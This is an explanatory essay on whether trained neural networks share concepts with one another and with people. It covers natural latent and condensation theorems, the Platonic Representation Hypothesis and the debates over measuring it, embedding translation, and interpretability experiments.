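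### Why Bob's latents determine Alice's

Bob can use any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell think this requirement is reasonable, since people who build generative models usually want the latents to explain how the observables are related. Their central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent.

The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ′ is redundant, so that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal Λ′. Given the value of Bob's mediator, Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Λ′ has only one possible value once we know Λ.

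If the conditions hold approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

where ε is the mediation error of Λ.

Alice's natural latent is redundant, so Bob's latents determine it as long as they mediate. In the word example, Bob might use the topic, the first word, or the topic together with some irrelevant fact about the weather. In each case, knowing the value of his latent is enough to work out the topic.

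The converse is also true. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob could use. X₁ always mediates, as the first word did, so Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

People can sometimes translate latents that aren't natural. In the earlier example of rotated latents, a doctor who knew the angle could convert her infection and dehydration scores exactly into the machine's factors. Her infection score isn't natural, though, because neither reading determines it. A machine that used the first reading as its latent would predict both readings just as well, but nobody could recover the infection score from that latent.

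The guarantee also works in only one direction. Bob's latents determine Alice's natural latent, but they may contain much that hers leaves out. If both use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's.

### Coins and gases

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which redundancy is only approximate. Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and records the median, which is heads if heads came up more often than tails. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly, since the tosses are independent once we know it. The median is nearly redundant, since someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

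Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand tosses reveal the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible coins are that close to fair. For those coins, the median is nearly a 50/50 guess, which carries about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average over all coins should be about 0.06 bits.

The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound counts the redundancy error once for each batch. But the first batch determines Carol's median exactly, so tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

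A small average uncertainty still allows mistakes. If 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about a yes-or-no question, the best guess may be wrong in up to 6% of cases. This hardly matters for Carol, because her mistakes involve coins that are almost fair, but it would matter a lot for a safety rule if the mistakes were concentrated in the dangerous cases.

Carol's median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. If we know only that heads came up more often in the first batch, the bias could be anything from about a half to 1, so the exact number of heads would still help to predict the second batch. The bias still determines the median, because the theorem requires only that the median be redundant and that the bias mediate. Likewise, a human concept that is not a mediator could be safe to translate if the machine's latents mediate.

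Temperature is the standard physical example. In Wentworth's box of gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between distant chunks, because once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of another far away. Wentworth and Lorell offer this example as intuition, without proof.

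They also suggest why different minds might arrive at natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, so a system with a bottleneck between what it sees and what it predicts would tend to pass natural latents through the bottleneck. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs would tend to track it.

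### Limits of the guarantee

Alice and Bob have to give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, two parts of the world, and agree on where one part ends and the other begins. This is a strong assumption about a person and a machine, since people often build machines to predict better than they can. But Alice and Bob don't have to agree about the rest of the world.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common fact and are independent given that fact. The doctor's two normally distributed readings have no such fact in common. Any value of one can occur with any value of the other, so no non-constant function of the first always equals a function of the second. Approximate natural latents are more common, but some distributions have no approximate one either.

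The theorem also shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. If Bob's latent were a raw photograph, the theorem would imply that the colour of the bike is some function of the photograph, which was already obvious. For an AI that thinks in quantum fields, as in Wentworth's toy case, the function could be too long for anyone to write down. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would need to discover which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world, and that this is hard.

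### Consent and wellbeing

The concepts people most want an AI to have, such as a person's wellbeing over the past year, are less like temperature. Her diary, medical record and friends' impressions each provide some evidence of her wellbeing, but none is conclusive. Larger chunks of evidence would help, as larger batches of tosses did for Carol. Two random halves of the year's days would probably give similar estimates of how her year went. But if she hid her unhappiness from everyone, more days of evidence wouldn't help, because they would all be misleading in the same way.

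Consent is a harder case. Suppose X₁ is a signed form and X₂ is a recording of the patient agreeing to an operation. Every patient in the records has both, but surgeons misled 10% of them about the risks. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient really consented, and neither the form nor the recording removes any of it, because both show only that the patient appeared to consent. The theorem can guarantee that a machine's latents capture this appearance, but not that they capture whether the patient really consented.

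We could choose better observables, such as what the surgeon told the patient beforehand or how the patient reacts when she finds out. Either might reveal whether she was misled. But if nobody ever finds out, there will be no reaction to observe. Redundancy tends to fail when somebody has successfully hidden the truth, which is also when people would most want the machine's help.

The theorem gives a more hopeful result if X₁ and X₂ are two halves of a large library and the latent is what people mean by "consent". Either half contains enough laws, novels and arguments to work out most of the meaning. A machine whose latents account for everything the two halves share would therefore have to contain that meaning, at least approximately. When people referred to consent, the machine would have something that matched what they meant. But it might still be unable to recognise consent in a particular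 patient, or might not use the concept when choosing its actions.

### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker, "stochastic" definition of a natural latent. It requires that X₂ add no information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa, but neither has to determine the latent. The topic combined with a private coin toss would qualify, although no word reveals the result of the toss.

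The stochastic definition is easier to meet in cases like Carol's. No number of tosses determines every decimal place of the bias, so the exact bias can't meet the stricter, "deterministic" definition. It comes fairly close to meeting the stochastic one, because the first 1,000 tosses provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and the next 1,000 add only about half a bit. But in their March 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell could prove only a weaker theorem for the stochastic definition, which guaranteed that Alice's latent was a stochastic function of Bob's, so that knowing his gave probabilities for hers.

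The stricter definition, introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, gives a cleaner guarantee, but fewer latents meet it. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that this made no practical difference, because a deterministic natural latent with comparable errors would exist wherever a stochastic one did. This is easy to show when the errors are zero. The possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, as the animal words and tool words do, and the name of the block is a deterministic natural latent.

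The approximate case was much harder. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. On 22 August they published their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the errors grew by a factor of at most about nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that they couldn't repair. The translation theorems were unaffected, because they concern deterministic latents directly, but it was no longer clear how often such latents exist.

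Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total errors at most C times those of the best stochastic latent, where C is a fixed number. He had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also worked for a formal statement of the conjecture that another researcher had already written independently.

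The first value of C was 1,771, which is too large to be very useful. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, the deterministic errors could be almost 18 bits, more than the entropy of most everyday concepts. Readers soon reduced C to 698 and then 96, which still allows an error of about 1 bit, as much as the whole uncertainty in a yes-or-no question. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2, though nobody has proved it. If it is, the stricter definition loses very little.

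### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the observables have in common, but most concepts apply to only some things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with systems of overlapping concepts. A review of the theory, *Condensation*, compares it to organising notebooks at an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a tag that matches any of the questions. The only aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Notes on fluid mechanics and on population dynamics both rely on differential equations, so it's best to keep the equations in one notebook with both tags. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, the clerk would fetch the equations twice for a visitor who asked about both.

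In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are the observables and the notebooks are latents. Each latent Y_A has a scope A, which is the set of observables it contributes to. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The conditioned score for a question about a set S of observables is

score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents with scopes larger than A that contain A)

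where the sum covers every scope A that overlaps S. The clerk will already have fetched the notebooks with the wider scopes, so the narrower ones don't need to repeat what is in them. The score can never be lower than H(X_S), the entropy of the observables in question.

*Elementary Condensation* compares three ways to store a text of three words. The topic carries 1 bit of information, and so does the choice between the two words on that topic.

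| How the topic is stored | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three words |
|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 | 6 |
| With word 1, and once for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Once for all three words | 3 | 4 |
| *Lowest possible score* | *3* | *4* |

The third arrangement is a perfect condensation, which means it gets the lowest possible score for every question. A system of latents is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. First, each observable in a latent's scope determines the latent on its own, as each word determines the topic. Second, the latents depend on one another only through latents with wider scopes.

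A larger example has 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, in two groups of nearby clusters. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones gets a perfect score on a question about all 36 points, but it needs the information for all of them to answer a question about the last point alone. A generative neural network that turns a single random vector into the whole picture has the same weakness. A model with latents for the shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster scores well on most questions. It isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough idea of where the centre of its cluster is.

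For any scope A, a system's bundle consists of the latent Y_A and all the latents whose scopes contain A. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem shows that if two systems are perfect condensations of the same observables, each system's bundle for A determines the other's. The individual latents can still differ. For example, Alice might store the topic for all three words, then store for word 1 which of the topic's two words it is. Bob might store the topic in the same way but record word 1 in full. Their latents for word 1 differ, but each contains the same information once combined with the topic. A more general version of the theorem covers imperfect systems. It limits how much uncertainty remains about one system's latent once a suitable, often somewhat larger, set of the other's latents is known.

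Natural latents are a special case. Suppose that Λ is a natural latent over several observables. We can give Λ a scope that covers all of them and then store each observable by itself. The conditioned score for a set S is

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ, X_S) = H(X_S)

where the sum covers the observables in S. The first equality follows from mediation and the second from redundancy, so this is a perfect condensation. Two natural latents over the same observables give two perfect condensations. No scope is wider than the full set, so the objectivity theorem implies that each natural latent determines the other. If the natural latent is only approximate, both kinds of error add to the score.

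### Where condensation runs out

Some simple systems have no perfect condensation, or even a close approximation. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is lit when exactly one of them is up. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, any two of the three observables (the two switches and the lamp) are independent. A shared latent would have to be something that each observable determines, so there is none here. Storing the observables separately takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits because the switches determine the lamp.

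*Condensation* lists other limitations. The theory ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, and the rules for fetching notebooks are artificial, according to the review. The choice of observables also matters, because dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it.

*Elementary Condensation* provides some evidence of how much this choice can matter. Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding good latents, so the post took candidates from the internal activations of small language models. It compared features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, with features from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible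 improvement in the score. On random web extracts, no method beat storing every word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. The observables in these tests were positions in the text, such as the third word. Positions have some consistent meaning in the openings of children's stories, where the autoencoder did help, but almost none in random extracts. The post suggests that grammatical units might work better.

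In another test, the only shared concept was the identity of the first of several words drawn at random from a pool of 50. Principal component analysis scored best. The autoencoder used its four yes-or-no features to detect particular words such as "gym", each of which was rare, while principal component analysis divided the whole pool in four rough ways. The score therefore depends on whether a method's features have the same form as the concept. The author did not test the objectivity theorem, which would require checking whether two systems with good scores agree on their concepts.

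Eisenstat has since described what he calls almost perfect condensation. It requires only that any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope approximately determine the latent, instead of requiring every observable in the scope to determine it. He expects the latents of two such systems to match one to one if the scopes are also different enough from one another. However, his argument is informal, and his main example, adding up rolls of biased dice, is artificial.

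Many natural cases don't have well-separated scopes. Suppose one latent describes the shape of a tree in a picture and another describes one of its branches. We would like to infer the tree's shape without looking at the branch, but if the branch makes up much of the tree, the rest of the picture may not contain enough information to do so.

Without this separation, Eisenstat expects each latent in one system to correspond to a few in the other. He illustrates this with a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. Suppose the walk has 1,000 steps. Alice first records its position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and continues to divide the intervals. Bob does the same but starts at step 400. Both are good descriptions, because once we know the position at any recorded step, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it. But Bob's first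 latent doesn't match Alice's. The walk typically moves about 10 units in 100 steps, so the position at step 400 gives a poor estimate of the position at step 500. If Bob has also recorded steps 480 and 520, he can estimate Alice's value to within about 3.

Human concepts may often correspond in this few-to-one way. Two cultures could divide life into stages at different ages, so that neither had a single word for what the other calls "youth", but each could explain the other's term with two or three of its own. Eisenstat doesn't know whether this correspondence is the best possible result for the random walk. He also leaves open whether it extends to harder cases such as the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that forms patterns of every size near a critical temperature.

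### Objections to the mathematics

Wentworth's earlier theorems concerned information that survives a long series of intermediate steps. In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed his research programme and objected that these theorems applied only in an infinite limit, with no estimate of the error in a finite system. They also saw a gap between the theorems and the claim that different minds learn the same abstractions, and wanted more experiments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that month that the technical ideas had not impressed him so far.

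The later theorems answer the first objection. They apply to finite systems and show how errors in the conditions affect the conclusion, although the bound for converting stochastic latents is still too loose to help much. They also narrow the gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner described, because the two agents may have quite different models. But they still assume that Bob's latents mediate. A network could predict text well even if its latents captured only part of what two passages have in common, and the missing part might include the concept Alice cares about. To check this, researchers would have to measure how much one passage still reveals about the other once they know the network's activations.

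## Do trained models end up with human concepts?

The theorems about natural latents and condensation describe when two models must share a concept. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks share concepts with one another or with us. These experiments test three different claims: that networks agree with one another, that they contain human concepts, and that they reason with those concepts. People often take evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

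If two hospitals each train a machine on patient records and both machines learn the same factor, that factor may still not match a human concept such as pneumonia. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) similarly argues that two language models could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. If a technician can work out from one machine's factors which patients have pneumonia, that machine contains the concept in some form, but it may not use the concept to predict who will recover.

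### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same world behind them.

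A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. We can't compare two networks' embeddings number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other. But we can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues did this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model finds the ten pictures most similar to, say, a picture of a heron, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the heron's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the heron scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all n items:

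score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i according to model A, and k is 10. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of visual tasks had embeddings more similar to one another. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its embeddings were to those of vision models. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning that even the best-matched pair shared fewer than two nearest neighbours in ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

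Researchers have also run the first layers of one network, converted the output with a simple function, and fed it into the later layers of another. A vision model trained on objects still worked well when joined this way to one trained on places.

Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network that has to do more has fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best option, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For one idealised kind of learner, they work out what the networks would converge on. The learner has to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The similarity it assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

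log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Suppose boats are in view 2% of the time, water 10% of the time, and both together 1.6%. They occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from words would get the same number, provided every event produced exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared a picture or a description.

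Real pictures and descriptions don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues mention that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect that networks trained on two kinds of data can agree only as far as the data share information. Concepts like consent and acceptability may also be hard to draw, so agreement between vision and language models isn't much evidence about them.

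All of this concerns whether networks agree with one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers also have no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging on.

### Neighbours and distances

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. If the embeddings are long and there are few items, unrelated networks will have a CKA well above zero. The widest networks in this comparison used about 8,000 numbers to describe each of only 1,024 items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network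 with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs to compare, and deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and find the best match between layers again. They repeat this many times to get a threshold τ, which unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. If the real score s is higher than τ, the calibrated score is

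(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Otherwise it is zero. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that matched on all the distances would also match on the neighbours.

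Two later papers dispute the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that calibrating the best match between layers can itself remove a trend. The shuffled data may score highest in layers where embeddings vary in many directions, even if the real match is elsewhere, and this chance score can grow with model size. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

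In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues point out that the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. This measure covers the whole data set without comparing distances, and it also rose with model size. They then required the distances to match as well. With a tolerance at which a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of a link's weight, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. Scores are bound to fall as the test gets stricter, but the tendency for larger models to agree more also weakened.

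However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree score therefore adds little to the neighbour score, and the evidence for large-scale agreement is weaker than it looks.

Agreement on neighbours may be enough for a person and a machine to communicate. We can explain "heron" by pointing to similar birds without agreeing on how much a heron differs from a stork. A rule with a similarity threshold, such as "avoid anything this similar to poison", would also require them to agree on distances.

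### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A set of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches. If only one other picture shows a car, it will be the nearest neighbour of a car in both networks, however differently they represent cars. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in a language model can be a caption about the same make of car.

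Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether agreement between models holds when better matches are available. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, but 0.8% in a set of 15 million. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of items, so that the number of neighbours grew with the set, agreement remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

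Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues make the same point, since the question is whether the networks agree at small scales. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test, so a larger data set doesn't make agreement impossible.

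Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 categories, using captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models rose until the captions reached 100–250 words and then stopped rising, which suggests that short captions don't fully explain the gap. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, measured by how the models ranked all the distances between items.

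These results don't clearly show that the gap is widest for fine distinctions. Among pictures in the same category, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% as high as agreement between vision models. With each category replaced by its average, the figure was about 84%. The test with millions of items is better evidence that the models diverge on details.

If this pattern held between people and machines, a machine could easily share our distinction between lung disease and a broken leg but draw the line between asthma and bronchitis differently. Most instructions would work, and failures would occur in cases near a boundary.

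### More capable models

Huh and colleagues predicted that networks would agree more as they improved. In 2026, Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, including newer ones. When they measured improvement with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models agreed with vision models less than the old trend predicted, and the trend line fitted them worse than assuming they all had the same average level of agreement. When they used two older measures, which are closer to the task of predicting text, the trend partly continued.

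In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor captions hid the trend. They compared 21 language models with one vision model on different sets of pictures and captions, and measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and agreement with the vision model |
|---|---|
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
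| Short captions written by a machine | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Long, detailed captions written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend held for the shortened captions, so length alone doesn't explain the difference, which seems to depend on how well a caption describes the picture. Agreement also rose with scores on a science test (a correlation of 0.73) but had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test. Herbst and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the world is more likely than mathematical skill to have a counterpart in a vision model.

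On the better captions, some pairs of vision and language models had a neighbour score above 0.3, higher than the score for CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. Two models of the same kind scored around 0.5.

The trend therefore seems to continue on good data, at least for some abilities. But 21 models from a few families are a small sample, and agreement can rise without ever becoming complete. These tests also require access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can't run them on the leading companies' closed models.

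### Translation without paired examples

Huh and colleagues suggested that if networks share enough structure, we might be able to translate between them without knowing which embeddings correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for doing this with text encoders, which are networks that turn a passage into an embedding. The usual way to learn a translation between two encoders is to run the same passages through both. Vec2vec learns one using only a collection of embeddings from each encoder, without the passages or any matching pairs.

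Each encoder has an adapter that converts its embeddings into a shared space. Training adjusts the system so that translated embeddings look like real ones from the other encoder, and so that translating an embedding to the other encoder's space and back recovers the original. This works only if the two sets of embeddings have similar enough shapes. It is like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country by their coastlines and the positions of their cities.

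In one test, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings into the space of an encoder called GTR, then looked for the correct match among 8,192 real GTR embeddings. The correct match ranked first 99% of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was 4,169, about the same as chance. A standard statistical method for matching two distributions did only somewhat better, with an average rank of 2,774.

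This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a correlation between scores. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, vec2vec produces the translation. However, both encoders learned from text, and the test passages came from the same collection as the training passages. Koepke and colleagues note that similar methods for matching pictures with text have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories. Translating into human concepts would also require some record of how people arrange them, since people don't have embeddings to copy.

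### Networks and people

Researchers can get such a record by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from a hammer, a dog and a cat treats the dog and the cat as more similar to each other than to the hammer. With enough answers, researchers can build an embedding of the objects that reflects people's judgments and compare it with a network's.

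In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues used this method in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million answers from AI models about 1,854 objects and summarised them with 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and they grouped objects much as people do. The embeddings also matched activity patterns in human brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

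This is some of the best evidence that models contain human concepts of everyday objects. But the embeddings come from the models' answers, and a model trained on a lot of text about dogs and hammers could give human-like answers without organising its own predictions around those concepts. Wentworth's machine that passes an exam by modelling the examiner raises the same difficulty.

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence from inside networks. Vision models that recognise objects better tend to match brain recordings more closely, although one study found that the training data also made a large difference. Huh and colleagues also worked out how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in pictures, and separately from language models. Both methods roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours in human perception, even though neither used measurements of human vision.

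More capable networks don't always represent the world more like people do. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision models with human similarity judgments. A model's size and design made almost no difference to the match, while its training data and training task mattered much more. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others poorly, such as royalty and sport. A crown and a throne look different, but a human institution connects them. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts will diverge more the more they depend on the thinker.

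In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' categories with human ones. They used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). When the researchers grouped the items by their embeddings in language models, the groups matched the human categories much better than chance. But the embeddings only weakly reflected how typical each item was of its category.

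They also measured how efficiently people and models sort things. Their score has the form

complexity + β · distortion

Complexity is how much information an item's category retains about it, distortion is how much the items in a category differ from one another, and the constant β sets the balance between the two. Giving every bird its own category would eliminate distortion but make the system complex, while using a single category for everything would make the system simple but increase distortion. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept less efficient categories because they need concepts that are rich and adapt to the context. If so, training a model mainly to compress its data well could lead it away from human concepts, even when it learns from human language.

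### Finding concepts inside a network

Researchers also look for concepts in a network's activations. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, or look for a direction in which the activations change with that property. Pierucci and colleagues list many successes, including sentiment, grammatical structure, places and dates, and whether a statement is true. But they point out that nearly all of these methods start with a concept people already have. A researcher who looks for sentiment can find it without learning what other concepts the network has. The successes show that networks and people share many concepts, but not what proportion of a network's concepts are shared.

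Nobody tells sparse autoencoders which features to find, which seems to avoid this problem, but the features they find depend partly on their random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only those starting values. For one autoencoder with 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features also appeared in a run with different starting values. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others, but features varied between runs in three language models.

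The language model was the same each time, so this shows that the same activations can be broken down in several ways. It isn't evidence that networks differ from one another. As with the rotated latents for infection and dehydration, a good reconstruction doesn't determine which variables are real. A feature that responds to "consent" in one run and is missing from the next may still be useful for finding text about consent, but we can't conclude that the model uses it as a unit. Features that recur in many runs are better candidates for units the model uses.

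### Predicting orbits without forces

None of these results shows that a network uses human concepts to reach its conclusions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using an example from physics. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early seventeenth century, but it was Isaac Newton who explained them with a force that also applies to falling objects. For two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

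F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect.

They then gave it a little more training, this time to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already represented the orbits in terms of masses and forces should have learned this easily and applied it correctly to new cases. When the researchers used a program to find the simple formula that best fitted the predicted forces, it produced a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned many separate rules for continuing an orbit rather than a general law.

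A similar test with the board game Othello suggests that a network may learn mainly the distinctions its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues had a network trained on sequences of moves reconstruct the board. When it got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network was trained only to predict legal moves, so it had little need to distinguish boards that allowed the same moves. Likewise, the frog that only laid eggs had little need to distinguish the freshest pools from the saltiest, and saw them as one colour.

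This is good evidence that a network can predict well without reasoning with human concepts, but it doesn't show that networks in general lack them. The orbit network had one narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many things. A language model trained on physics textbooks also has Newton's law stated in its training data. To find out whether it reasons with the law, we would have to change its internal representation of mass, for example, and see whether its predictions changed as Newton's formula requires.

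### Shared data

Sceptics of the Platonic hypothesis have a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, and language models learn from text people chose to write. Both contain many cars, dogs and faces because people care about them. Cameras also record roughly the range of light that human eyes can see. Two networks trained on such data could agree because they have learned how people photograph and describe the world, rather than how the world is divided independently of us.

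Adding more data wouldn't necessarily remove this influence, because satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed to measure what interested them. Even a network that learned about the world at every scale might end up with several overlapping sets of concepts, each suited to one scale. Physicists, for example, describe light as rays when they design glasses. But the ray model predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together at the edge of a bright curve, like the one at the bottom of a cup, so there physicists need to describe light as a wave.

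Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. They note that researchers often try to make AI systems that resemble people, and that most developers use similar hardware, which favours similar designs. They also accept that a system built for one special purpose might find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality.

The sceptics' explanation is fairly reassuring for an AI trained on human data, because if its concepts come from human text and pictures, many of them should resemble ours. But if the model later learns mostly from simulations, instruments or its own experiments, we would have less reason to expect its new concepts to match ours.

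The natural test is to compare networks that learned from other sources. In 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 scientific models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some learned from chemical formulas written as text, and others from the positions of atoms or from proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the better the models were, the more similarly they represented matter. On very different structures, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information, so their agreement there was a sign of what they had all failed to learn.

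These results show that networks can converge without photographs or ordinary language. Their convergence is harder to attribute to human culture, but people still chose the molecules and the physical quantities for the models to predict. The results show only that the models agree with one another, not whether a chemist would recognise the variables they share.

There is less evidence about systems that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions. Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics. Such systems could learn a lot from their own experience, as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself without studying any human games.

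## Could a machine have concepts that people cannot express?

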